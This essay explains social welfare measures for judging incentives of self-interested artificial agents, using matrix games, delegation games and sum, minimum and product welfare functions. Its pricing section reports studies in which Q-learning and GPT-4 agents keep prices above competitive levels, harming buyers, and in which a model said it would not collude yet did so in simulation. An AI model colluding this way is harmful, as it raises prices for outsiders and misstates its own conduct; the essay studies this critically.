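# Social welfare as a standard for the incentives of self-interested artificial agents, and how it is measured in matrix games

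## Matrix games, payoffs and self-interested learners

In economics and game theory, social welfare measures how good an outcome is for all the parties it affects, taken together. Researchers who study artificial agents use it to judge situations in which several agents each pursue their own reward, because such agents can reach an outcome that is worse for every agent than another they could have reached. The simplest models of these situations are matrix games, the best known of which is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

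*Game Theory Week 1*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a version in which the players are two users of a computer network. Each user sends data packets with either a correct or a defective implementation of TCP, the protocol that manages most internet traffic. Only the correct implementation slows down when the network is crowded. If both users run the correct implementation, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If both run the defective one, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If they differ, the user with the correct implementation has a delay of 4 milliseconds and the other has no delay.

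Now hand the choice to two artificial agents, A and B, and subtract each delay from 4, so that a higher number is better. Call the correct implementation "cooperate" and the defective one "defect". The results fit into four cells, with A's number first and B's second:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in either case, and B faces the same comparison because the table is symmetric. Both therefore defect and get a total of 2, when they would have gotten 6 if both had cooperated.

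The name comes from an older story, which *Game Theory intro* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2006) recounts in a footnote. Two prisoners are suspected of a crime, each can confess or deny it, and the numbers represent the lengths of their jail terms. A prisoner who denies the crime is cooperating with the other prisoner, and one who confesses is defecting.

### The basic terms

In a matrix game, each player chooses one action, at the same time as the others, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. The actions here are cooperate and defect. The payoff, called the reward in machine learning, is the number a player tries to maximize.

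A player can also choose its action at random by following a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. If B cooperates half the time, A averages 1.5 from cooperating (half of 3 plus half of 0) and 2.5 from defecting (half of 4 plus half of 1). Defecting is again better by 1, and it would be for any other probability. A dominant action is one that is best for a player whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is dominant for both players.

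A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player that switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players.

To compare outcomes from the standpoint of both players, game theorists often begin with an idea from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. In *Pareto Optimality*, another set of slides from the same course, Jackson and colleagues call one outcome better than another when it is at least as good for every agent and some agent strictly prefers it. A change to a better outcome in this sense is called a Pareto improvement. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is one example, since both players' payoffs rise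 from 1 to 3. But the test cannot rank many pairs of outcomes, such as 3 and 3 against 4 and 0, where a move in either direction makes one player worse off.

Adding up the payoffs does rank them, with 6 against 4. For now, welfare means the sum of all payoffs, although other definitions exist, some of which depend only on the worst-off party's payoff.

An artificial agent usually acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The payoffs matter because principals bear the consequences. If two companies each deploy a network program with the instruction to keep that company's own delay low, both programs do what their principals asked, and both companies wait 3 milliseconds instead of 1. The term "principal" comes from economics, where the task of designing an employment contract that best motivates an employee is called the principal-agent problem (Willis, Du and colleagues,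 2023). That problem concerns agents that serve their principals badly, whereas the companies in the network example face longer delays even though each program serves its principal faithfully.

### When a game is a social dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is one kind of social dilemma, which Willis and colleagues describe as a situation in which selfish behaviour does better than collective behaviour within a group, but groups that behave collectively do better than selfish groups. Their examples include farmers who routinely give antibiotics to their animals. Each farmer benefits, but society is harmed by the resistant bacteria that result. The farmers would all prefer mutual restraint to mutual selfishness, but they are "individually powerless to bring this about".

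A symmetric game with two players and two actions is defined by four payoffs, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) label R, P, T and S in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, and P is the punishment for mutual defection. When the players choose differently, the defector receives T, for temptation, and the cooperator receives S, for sucker. In the network example, R is 3, S is 0, T is 4 and P is 1.

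Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, count a game as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions, which they take from the work of Michael Macy and Andreas Flache:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation is better than cooperating against a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation is better than an equal chance of being the lone defector or the lone cooperator.
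4. T > R or P > S: a player has some reason to defect.

The condition 2R > T + S means that two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Together with R > P, it also guarantees that mutual cooperation has the highest sum of payoffs of the four outcomes, so in every game on this list, welfare is highest when both players cooperate. The condition R > S is redundant. If T > R, then 2R > T + S implies R > S, and if P > S, then R > P implies it.

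The last condition contains two separate reasons to defect, called greed and fear. Greed is T minus R, the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is P minus S, the loss that a player avoids by defecting when the other defects too. Both terms refer only to differences in payoff. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, likewise states that they do not refer to emotions or thought processes. If either difference is negative, that reason to defect is absent and the player does better by cooperating in that situation.

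Greed and fear also give a compact formula for the pull of defection. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. Then the expected gain from defecting instead of cooperating is

p × greed + (1 − p) × fear.

When the other player is sure to cooperate only greed counts, and when it is sure to defect only fear does.

### Three games with one set of payoffs

Which of the two reasons is present determines which game the players are in. Baumann and colleagues fix R at 3 and P at 1 throughout, so that greed and fear alone tell the games apart:

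| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other. Swerving counts as cooperation and driving on as defection. A driver who goes on while the other swerves wins, and if both go on they crash. A crash has a payoff of 1, the lowest in the game. It doesn't matter that this number is positive, because a player's choice depends only on the differences between payoffs. Greed is positive in this game, but fear is negative because swerving is the better choice against a driver who is certain to go on (2 instead of 1). By the formula, driving on is the better choice only if the other driver swerves with a probability above two thirds. *Social dilemma for 30 years*, a review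 of the field, lists hawk-dove and snowdrift as other names for the game.

The temptation is 3.5 because of the condition on taking turns. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* reports simulations of Chicken with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for T, R, S and P. This is an ordinary Chicken game, but it fails the condition because T + S and 2R both equal 6. With S at 2, greed must be below 1 for the game to count as a social dilemma, and Baumann and colleagues set it at 0.5.

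In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only if both go after it, while each can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag counts as cooperation. A hare is worth less than a share of the stag, so nobody gains by deserting a partner who is hunting stag, and greed is negative. The risk is hunting stag alone and getting nothing. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms first makes the hare worth the same whatever the other hunter does, which would make T equal to P. He then allows a variant in which a hare hunter does slightly better if the other hunts stag, because there is less competition for the hares. The payoffs used here, with T at 2 and P at 1, fit that variant. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so with a probability above one half, which is why the game is also called the assurance game.

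Of the three games, only the Prisoner's Dilemma has a dominant action, defection, so its only equilibrium is mutual defection. Chicken has two pure-strategy equilibria, in each of which one player swerves (cooperates) and the other drives on (defects). The Stag Hunt also has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Chicken and the Stag Hunt each have a mixed-strategy equilibrium as well, in which each player cooperates with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between the two actions. That probability is two thirds in Chicken and one half in the Stag Hunt. Players in the Stag Hunt only have to reach mutual cooperation, because neither then gains by defecting, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma each would gain by defecting immediately.

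It is debatable how much we can learn about real conflicts from such small tables. Leibo and colleagues object that a matrix game treats cooperation as a single act, whereas real cooperation extends over time, comes in degrees and relies on partial information. They trained agents in two simulated worlds. In one, the agents gather apples and can knock each other out with a beam, and in the other, they hunt prey as a pair of wolves. Both worlds came out as Prisoner's Dilemmas when reduced to a table of four payoffs, yet the same factor encouraged cooperation among the gatherers and discouraged it among the wolves. Matrix games are therefore a good guide to how incentives work but a much weaker guide to what agents will do in a richer setting.

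### What a learner does, and what it means to change its incentives

Artificial agents can learn to defect without the reasoning that the players have used so far. A learning agent tries its actions, observes the rewards that follow, and becomes more likely to choose the actions that led to higher rewards. A self-interested learner adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own expected payoff. It does not need to know the payoff table or that another player exists. Leibo and colleagues' agents, for instance, treat each other as part of the environment and do not reason about each other's learning.

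Baumann and colleagues use very simple learners. Each has a single adjustable number, θ, and cooperates with probability e^θ / (1 + e^θ). At θ = 0 the agent cooperates half the time, at θ = 2 about 88 per cent of the time and at θ = −2 about 12 per cent. Over 4,000 episodes, each agent adjusts its θ in small steps to raise its expected payoff. Each episode is a separate game, and an agent with only one number to adjust cannot remember what the other did last time, so it cannot reward cooperation or retaliate against defection. When two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma at θ = 0, each earns 1.5 on average when it cooperates and 2.5 when it defects, so both gradually shift towards defection.

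Some learning rules can lead to cooperation instead. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, study learners that repeat an action if its payoff exceeded their aspiration level, a fixed standard of what is good enough. These learners also use only their own past choices and payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same four payoffs and an aspiration level of 2, mutual cooperation satisfies both players, mutual defection satisfies neither, and the learners can settle into lasting cooperation. They seek a satisfactory payoff rather than the highest one they can expect, so the claim that self-interested learners defect does not apply to every program that learns from reward.

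An agent's incentive to take an action is the difference between the reward it can expect from that action and from the alternative. Extra reward changes the incentive only if it changes this difference. Adding 2 to every cell of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives both agents more reward, but defection still yields 1 more than cooperation, so they learn the same behaviour as before. Adding 2 only when an agent cooperates raises R to 5 and S to 2, while T stays at 4 and P at 1. Greed and fear both fall to −1, so cooperation becomes the dominant action and the game is no longer a social dilemma, although the agents are as self-interested as before. Subtracting 2 when an agent defects would have the same effect on greed and fear.

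The extra reward can come from several places. Baumann and colleagues introduce a planning agent, an outside party that observes the players' actions and adds rewards or penalties to their payoffs. Willis and colleagues survey other methods. A designer can build an additional reward into the agent itself (reward shaping), or the agents can transfer part of their rewards to one another or sign binding contracts. All of these methods influence the learner by changing the gap between the payoffs of its actions, and they can change it in either direction. In the Stag Hunt, an extra reward of 2 for every hare would teach two hunters to leave the stag alone, just as reliably as an extra reward for hunting stag would teach them to cooperate.

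## The argument for judging incentives by everyone's welfare, and whose welfare counts

Whoever sets an extra reward has to know which behaviour it ought to encourage. The argument for judging results by the welfare of everyone affected has four premises:

1. Artificial agents increasingly act for different principals, whose interests partly conflict.
2. Each agent's training or instructions direct it to serve its own principal.
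3. In some of the situations where such agents meet, each agent's best action leaves all the principals worse off than they could have been.
4. Developers, platforms and regulators can change the agents' payoffs.

The people who set the payoffs therefore need a standard that covers everyone the agents affect. Checking the agents one at a time is not enough. An engineer who examined the two network programs separately would find no fault in either, because each keeps its own company's delay as low as it can.

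### How well the premises hold

The first premise is partly a forecast. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, although some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to military commanders. They expected such groups to become more common because an agent that acts and adapts by itself has an advantage over a system that must wait for a human.

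In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among several airlines that have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues report in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) that software vendors now supply designs for merchant agents that connect to a shop's catalogue, stock and prices and can prepare price changes for a person to approve. So rival firms are handing pricing decisions to software, though we don't know how often their agents interact or how freely they act.

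The second premise is close to a description of why firms buy agents. Fish and colleagues told their pricing agents that the "TOP PRIORITY" was the user's long-run profit, and it is hard to imagine a shop paying for an agent that gave equal weight to a competitor's profit. Language models also learn some general rules of conduct. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no. Yet the same model, GPT-4, kept prices well above the competitive level when they had it set prices in a simulated market.

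The third premise is limited to "some", so the Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to show that it can be true. How often it is true is an empirical question. Hammond and colleagues hold that in the vast majority of real interactions the parties' goals are neither identical nor completely opposed, which leaves room for shared losses. They give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. If every diner had such an assistant, the restaurants would fill up with bookings that nobody meant to keep.

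On the fourth premise, the power to change payoffs is unevenly spread. A platform or regulator sets the rules for all the agents, while a developer usually controls only its own. Hammond and colleagues doubt that a remedy will help if it requires changing the objectives of agents built by independent, self-interested companies. They add that methods for steering learners with payments have so far worked only with fairly simple agents and environments.

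Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because they describe facts and it recommends a standard. The argument also needs the premise that those who set the payoffs ought to care about everyone affected. Doing so is part of a public regulator's job. But a company that runs a marketplace may care mostly about its fees, and the argument gives it no reason to care more about everyone else.

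### Why faithful agents are not enough

One might hope to avoid the whole problem by making sure that each agent serves its own user well. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, examine this idea. In a delegation game, each principal leaves all the action to one agent. The game has two payoff tables for the same set of actions, one for the agents' rewards and one for what the principals get. Sourbut and colleagues then distinguish control (how well each agent serves its principal) from cooperation (how well the agents work together), and they measure two aspects of each on a scale from 0 to 1:

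| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How closely the agent's preferences match its principal's | How close the agent comes to its best response to the others |
| Cooperation | How closely the agents' preferences match one another's | How much of the welfare lost to selfish play the agents recover |

In the network game, selfish play gives a total of 2 and the best outcome gives a total of 6. If two fully capable agents reached a total of 4, they would recover half the loss from selfish play, so their collective capability would be 0.5.

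Large losses can occur even under perfect control. Sourbut and colleagues compare the loss with the range between all players getting their worst payoffs at once and all getting their best. In the network game, selfish play lowers the average payoff from 3 to 1 on a range of 0 to 4, a loss of half the range. They prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the entire range, even in a game with two players, two actions, a single equilibrium and agents that serve their principals perfectly.

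We can build such a game from the payoffs used so far by keeping R at 3 and P at 1 but setting T at 3.01 and S at 0.99. Greed and fear are now only 0.01 each, but defection is still dominant. The players lose 2 out of a range of 2.02, or 99 per cent. A very small incentive can therefore cause nearly the largest possible loss. Making the agents more faithful would not help, because they are already perfectly faithful.

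Cooperation without control goes wrong as well. Sourbut and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars that each choose between the autobahn (A) and a road along the beachfront (B). The cars' rewards depend on speed and comfort, but the passengers have tastes of their own:

| First car, second car | Rewards of the cars | Payoffs of the passengers |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
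| B, A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The autobahn is dominant for both cars, so both take it and the passengers get a total of 5. Suppose a designer notices the congestion and teaches the cars to maximize the sum of their rewards. Two outcomes now tie at 8. In one, the passengers get a total of 10, and in the other they get 6, because the first passenger wanted to see the sea and the car's reward doesn't include the view. The designer cannot distinguish the two outcomes using the rewards alone.

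When an agent's reward is a poor proxy for its principal's interests, the sum of rewards can rise while the people it is meant to represent gain less than they could, or nothing. Even a payoff table that captured the passengers' preferences exactly might not capture their wellbeing, since people sometimes want things that are bad for them. Hammond and colleagues use "welfare" to mean the extent to which a group of agents achieves its objectives, and they say explicitly that they don't mean wellbeing. Calculations with payoff tables can measure only welfare in this sense, unless someone has checked that the payoffs track wellbeing.

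Suppose that in the network game both agents have exactly their principals' preferences, but A's designer has written its rewards on a scale ten times as large as B's, which doesn't change what A prefers. If the two agents cooperate perfectly and choose the highest sum of rewards, A will defect while B cooperates, because 40 plus 0 is more than 30 plus 3. The companies then get 4 and 0, a total of 4 instead of the 6 they would get if both agents cooperated. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect control and perfect cooperation guarantee the principals an outcome that no change could improve for one of them without harming another, but guarantee the highest total only if all the agents' rewards are on the same scale relative to their principals' payoffs.

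Sourbut and colleagues also tested their four measures on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, and found that the principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability in these small games. Random games are very different from deployed systems, but the results suggest that work on control alone leaves part of the problem unsolved.

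### What the Pareto test leaves open

Perhaps a designer could look for Pareto improvements instead of using a sum as the standard. Nobody would then have to weigh one party's gain against another's loss. Hammond and colleagues use this test to define conflict as any outcome, among parties with partly opposed interests, that leaves room for a Pareto improvement.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the test rules out only mutual defection. A designer who relied on it alone would have no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to an outcome in which one player exploits the other. We can show without adding up any payoffs that selfish agents sometimes do badly. To decide what they should do instead, we usually need a social welfare function, a rule that turns the payoffs of all parties into one number or ranking. Examples include the sum, the minimum and the product of the payoffs.

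### Who belongs in the sum

So far everyone affected by the game has been a player or a player's principal. In the next example, two sellers with no costs offer the same good, and each sets a price of either 9 or 5. Three buyers value the good at 10, 10 and 7. Each buys one unit from the cheaper seller if the price is no higher than the buyer's value, and gains that value minus the price. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the sales evenly on average.

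| Prices | First seller | Second seller | Three buyers together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| 9 and 5 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| 5 and 9 | 15 | 0 | 12 | 27 |
| 5 and 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 12 | 27 |

For the sellers this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the high price is cooperation. Greed is 6 (15 minus 9) and fear is 7.5 (7.5 minus 0), so the low price is dominant. The sellers' joint profit is highest, at 18, when both charge 9. An engineer who knew only the sellers' payoffs would conclude that the pricing programs were stuck in an outcome that was worse for both sellers, and would reward the programs for keeping prices high.

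Counting the buyers' welfare as well reverses the conclusion. When both prices rise from 5 to 9, the sellers together gain 3 and the buyers together lose 10, so total welfare falls by 7. That 7 is the value of the good to the third buyer, who no longer gets it even though supplying it would cost nothing.

The Pareto test doesn't help here, because every change in the table makes at least one of the five people worse off. If the buyers paid each seller 2 in return for the lower price, all five could be better off than at the high price, but no one in the game arranges such a payment. Comparing totals shows that the lower price creates enough extra value to compensate the losers, whether or not anyone does so.

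In the example, the players are the pricing programs, and their principals are the shop owners. The buyers are outsiders who have no agent in the game and whose payoffs are not included in the sellers' payoff table. Hammond and colleagues treat unwanted cooperation between AI systems as a distinct kind of failure, which they call collusion. Usually, the players gain at someone else's expense.

Including outsiders does not always change the ranking of outcomes. If the farmers all held back on antibiotics, the patients who would otherwise catch a resistant infection would gain too, so adding them to the sum only strengthens the case for restraint. The sum also needs to include only people whose payoffs differ between outcomes, because anyone else adds the same amount to every total and cannot affect the ranking. In practice it can be hard to find everyone affected. Hammond and colleagues point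 out, for instance, that collusion between AI systems could force out firms in poorer regions as well as harm consumers.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Buyers may face high prices even when each seller's best action in a single round is the low price. Real sellers set prices repeatedly, which lets them escape the dilemma. Suppose a seller undercuts a price of 9 and gains 6 in that round. If both sellers then charge 5 in every later round, the first earns 7.5 per round instead of 9, and after four such rounds it has lost what it gained. A patient seller that expects this response will keep its price high, even if the sellers have made no agreement.

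*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* traces the concern that algorithms could learn to collude by themselves to about 2015. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), made the concern prominent. In that study, sellers set prices by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each available choice. Without communicating, the algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, a period of low prices followed, and then both gradually returned to the higher level.

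Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. In an earlier working paper, Assad and colleagues reported that in markets with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent if both did. If better demand forecasts explained the rise, a station that adopted alone should have gained too. The pattern therefore points to weaker competition, though it does not show what the algorithms had learned.

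Researchers disagree about whether the low prices that follow a price cut work as a punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) switched off learning in trained Q-learning agents and matched them with agents from other training runs. The agents retaliated against any unexpected price, even an increase that would have benefited both. When an opponent did punish price cuts, they undercut it anyway and were punished for it. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used a different learning method and found more support for the original account. In 36 per cent of his simulations, the learned punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable. Buyers pay the higher price under either account, but a regulator that wants to lower prices needs to know what keeps them high.

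It is also uncertain how often such learning would succeed outside a simulation. Frick's algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, which would take about 137 years if prices changed daily, or five weeks if they changed every minute. Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairings, in a market where the goods are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings were at or near the competitive price. The clearest exception was UCB, an algorithm that favors options it has rarely tried. Two sellers using it stayed close to the highest price allowed.

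Language models do not need the long training period. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a market closely modelled on that of Calvano and colleagues. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and it could leave notes for its next turn. It did not know the demand formula and could not message the other agent. The researchers did 21 runs with each of two prompts. Both prompts asked for long-run profit, but the first repeated that profit was important, while the second mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts but were higher with the first, and profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could earn.

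To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices than they had originally. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 in the one-round equilibrium and 1.92 for a monopolist, so two years of progress in language models had not removed the tendency to price above the equilibrium.

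We can use their demand formula to calculate how the higher price affects buyers. Moving from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price raises the two sellers' joint profit from 44.6 to 67.5. The buyers' gain, by the standard formula for this type of demand, falls from 71.5 to 32.7. As in the small pricing game, the buyers lose more than the sellers gain, so total welfare falls from about 116 to about 100.

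Such cooperation can also take forms other than high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several goods to produce and ended up dividing the market between them.

The results depend heavily on how a firm sets up its agent. Bichler and colleagues gave some language-model agents the full price history, including the other seller's prices, and asked for a new price every round. Pairs of these agents kept prices high even when they sold identical goods. Other agents saw only a summary and chose probabilities over prices, which then applied for 25 or 50 rounds. Pairs of these moved towards the competitive price without being told to consider buyers. This supports the fourth premise, since an ordinary design choice changed the outcome. The choice of standard also matters, because two sellers that looked only at their profits would prefer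 the first design, although the second is better for their customers.

The law may not correct this. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and programs can keep prices high without one. Fish and colleagues describe merchants who don't want to collude but end up charging too much after asking a language model for help with their prices. Such a merchant cares about profit but also about treating customers fairly and obeying the law, and an instruction to maximize profit leaves out the last two.

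## Ways of defining social welfare: sum, minimum and product

Once a designer knows whose payoffs to count, there is still the question of how to combine them. Take a version of Chicken in which two drivers get 3 each if both swerve and 0 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 6. The three most common measures of welfare disagree about which outcome is best:

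| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| One swerves | 1, 6 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Neither swerves | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the sum, one driver should swerve while the other drives on. By the minimum or the product, both should swerve. (The temptation of 6 is so large that the game fails the condition 2R > T + S, which is why mutual cooperation no longer has the highest sum.)

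A social welfare function W assigns a number W(r₁, …, rₙ) to every list of payoffs for n parties, and the welfare optimum is the outcome with the highest number. Abram Bergson introduced the term in 1938. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, describes it as a function whose form anyone may choose to suit their own ethical or political judgments.

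In practice people accept some limits on that freedom. A Pareto improvement should not lower welfare, and welfare should stay the same when two parties swap payoffs. The transfer principle, which goes back to the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, adds that welfare should not fall when a better-off party gives some of its payoff to a worse-off one and the gap between them shrinks. A stricter version requires welfare to rise. When payoffs of 4 and 0 become 3 and 1, the minimum rises from 0 to 1 and the product rises from 0 to 3, but the sum stays at 4, so it satisfies only the weaker version.

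### The sum and Harsanyi's theorem

The utilitarian function, W = r₁ + … + rₙ, counts a unit of payoff the same whoever receives it. The mean ranks outcomes the same way as long as the number of parties is fixed, as Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. A weighted sum, a₁r₁ + … + aₙrₙ, lets some parties count for more. For instance, a regulator might give every buyer a weight of 2 and every seller a weight of 1, although welfare would then change if a buyer and a seller swapped payoffs.

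Why add at all? According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the classical utilitarians took this step for granted, and John Harsanyi was the first to give compelling arguments for it. His best-known argument concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. It has three premises:

1. Each individual ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
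2. Society's ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. If at least one individual prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the first is better for society.

From these premises it follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with a positive weight for each.

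We can adapt Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof to two players who can each get 3 or 0. In one arrangement, a coin flip decides whether both players get 3 or both get 0. In the other, it decides which player gets 3 and which gets 0. Each player has a one-half chance of 3 under either arrangement, so both are indifferent, and by premise 3 the arrangements are equally good for society. By premise 2, each arrangement is worth the average of its two outcomes. If we set the social value of (0, 0) at zero, the value of (3, 3) must equal the value of (3, 0) plus the value of (0, 3). Social value is therefore the sum of a separate contribution from each player's payoff. Each contribution is proportional to the payoff because, when a lottery affects only one player, the social ranking must match that player's.

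The minimum cannot satisfy all three premises. With the first coin the average minimum is 1.5, and with the second it is 0, even though neither player cares which coin is used.

The conflict is sharper in the Chicken game above. If a coin decided which driver swerves, each would expect 3.5, the average of 1 and 6. Both would prefer this to the 3 that each gets when both swerve. But a designer who wanted the highest average minimum would forbid the coin, because one driver would always end up with 1. A designer who wanted the highest average product would also forbid it, because the product would be 6 instead of 9. Harsanyi's theorem implies that anyone who accepts premise 2 and departs from a weighted sum will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference in this way.

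The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so one party could have a weight of 1 and another a weight of 100. Equal weights require a further argument and a common unit for the payoffs. The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that its premises become inconsistent when two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities.

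In one of their examples, A gives an event a probability of 60 per cent and B gives it 40 per cent. A bet pays A 20 and costs B 10 if the event happens, and pays B 20 and costs A 10 if it doesn't. Each expects to gain 8, so both want the bet, but for opposite reasons. If the possible loss rises from 10 to 22, each still expects to gain 3.2, although together they are certain to lose 2. It is hard to see why a designer should respect this kind of agreement, and two learning agents with different experience could easily reach it.

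Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, so their sum may not measure total well-being. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact numerical scale before decision theory supplied one, so there was no established quantity for Harsanyi to get wrong. She considers the dispute largely semantic. For a program that maximizes expected reward, the reward is by construction a utility in Harsanyi's sense, but it may not track anything the program's principal values, as with the self-driving cars.

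The most common complaint about the sum is that it ignores how payoffs are divided, so 4 and 0 are as good as 2 and 2. Utilitarians usually answer that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a sum of wellbeing already favors equal incomes. That works if the payoffs measure wellbeing, but not if they measure profit or the number of apples an agent has collected. Utilitarians can also point out that a larger total leaves enough to compensate the losers, as in the pricing example. In the Chicken game, both drivers would have 3.5 if the one who gets 6 gave the other 2.5, but nothing in the game makes the driver do so.

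### The minimum and leximin

The egalitarian function is W = min(r₁, …, rₙ), the payoff of the worst-off party. Its usual source is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which holds that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the people who have least. Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, in case it turned out to be theirs.

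Harsanyi had already used a similar thought experiment to reach the opposite conclusion. An observer who has an equal chance of being anyone and maximizes expected utility will choose the society with the highest average utility. Mongin and Pivato note that Rawls rejected both the equal chances and the use of probabilities to represent the observer's ignorance of who they will be. In the Chicken game, Harsanyi's observer would choose the outcome where only one driver swerves, because the average payoff is 3.5 rather than 3, while Rawls's would choose the outcome where both swerve, because the lowest payoff is 3 rather than 1.

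Taking the lowest payoff simplifies Rawls's view somewhat. According to Harsanyi, Rawls came to identify the worst-off by their share of "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than by their utility.

The minimum is the same for payoffs of 1 and 1 as for payoffs of 1 and 2, although the second pair is a Pareto improvement on the first. Leximin, which Sen proposed in 1970, fixes this by comparing the worst-off parties first, then the second worst-off if the worst-off are tied, and so on. Leximin is a ranking rather than a formula, because no function can assign numbers to all possible lists of payoffs in a way that reproduces it.

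A more serious problem is that the minimum and leximin both rank payoffs of 1 and 1 above payoffs of 0.99 and 1,000, so the smallest loss to the worst-off party outweighs any gain to everyone else. Rawls replied that his principle was meant for the basic institutions of a society, not for abstract cases like this one. That reply may work in political philosophy, but it is of little use to a designer of incentives, who has to work with payoff tables like this.

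### The product of gains

The third function comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Each party has a baseline d, the payoff it would get if there were no agreement. Nash welfare is the product of the gains over these baselines:

W = (r₁ − d₁) × … × (rₙ − dₙ).

Nash derived the product from four conditions on a good agreement. The agreement should be Pareto efficient. Parties in identical positions should get identical payoffs. The units and zero points of the payoffs should not matter. Removing an option the parties would not have chosen should not change the result. Only the product meets all four, provided the parties can also agree on lotteries.

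The product measure counts gains and losses in proportion to what each party has. When the outcome in the Chicken game changes from (3, 3) to (1, 6), one driver's payoff doubles but the other's falls to a third, so the product falls from 9 to 6. Very unequal outcomes score badly, and an outcome that leaves one party with no gain scores zero however well the others do.

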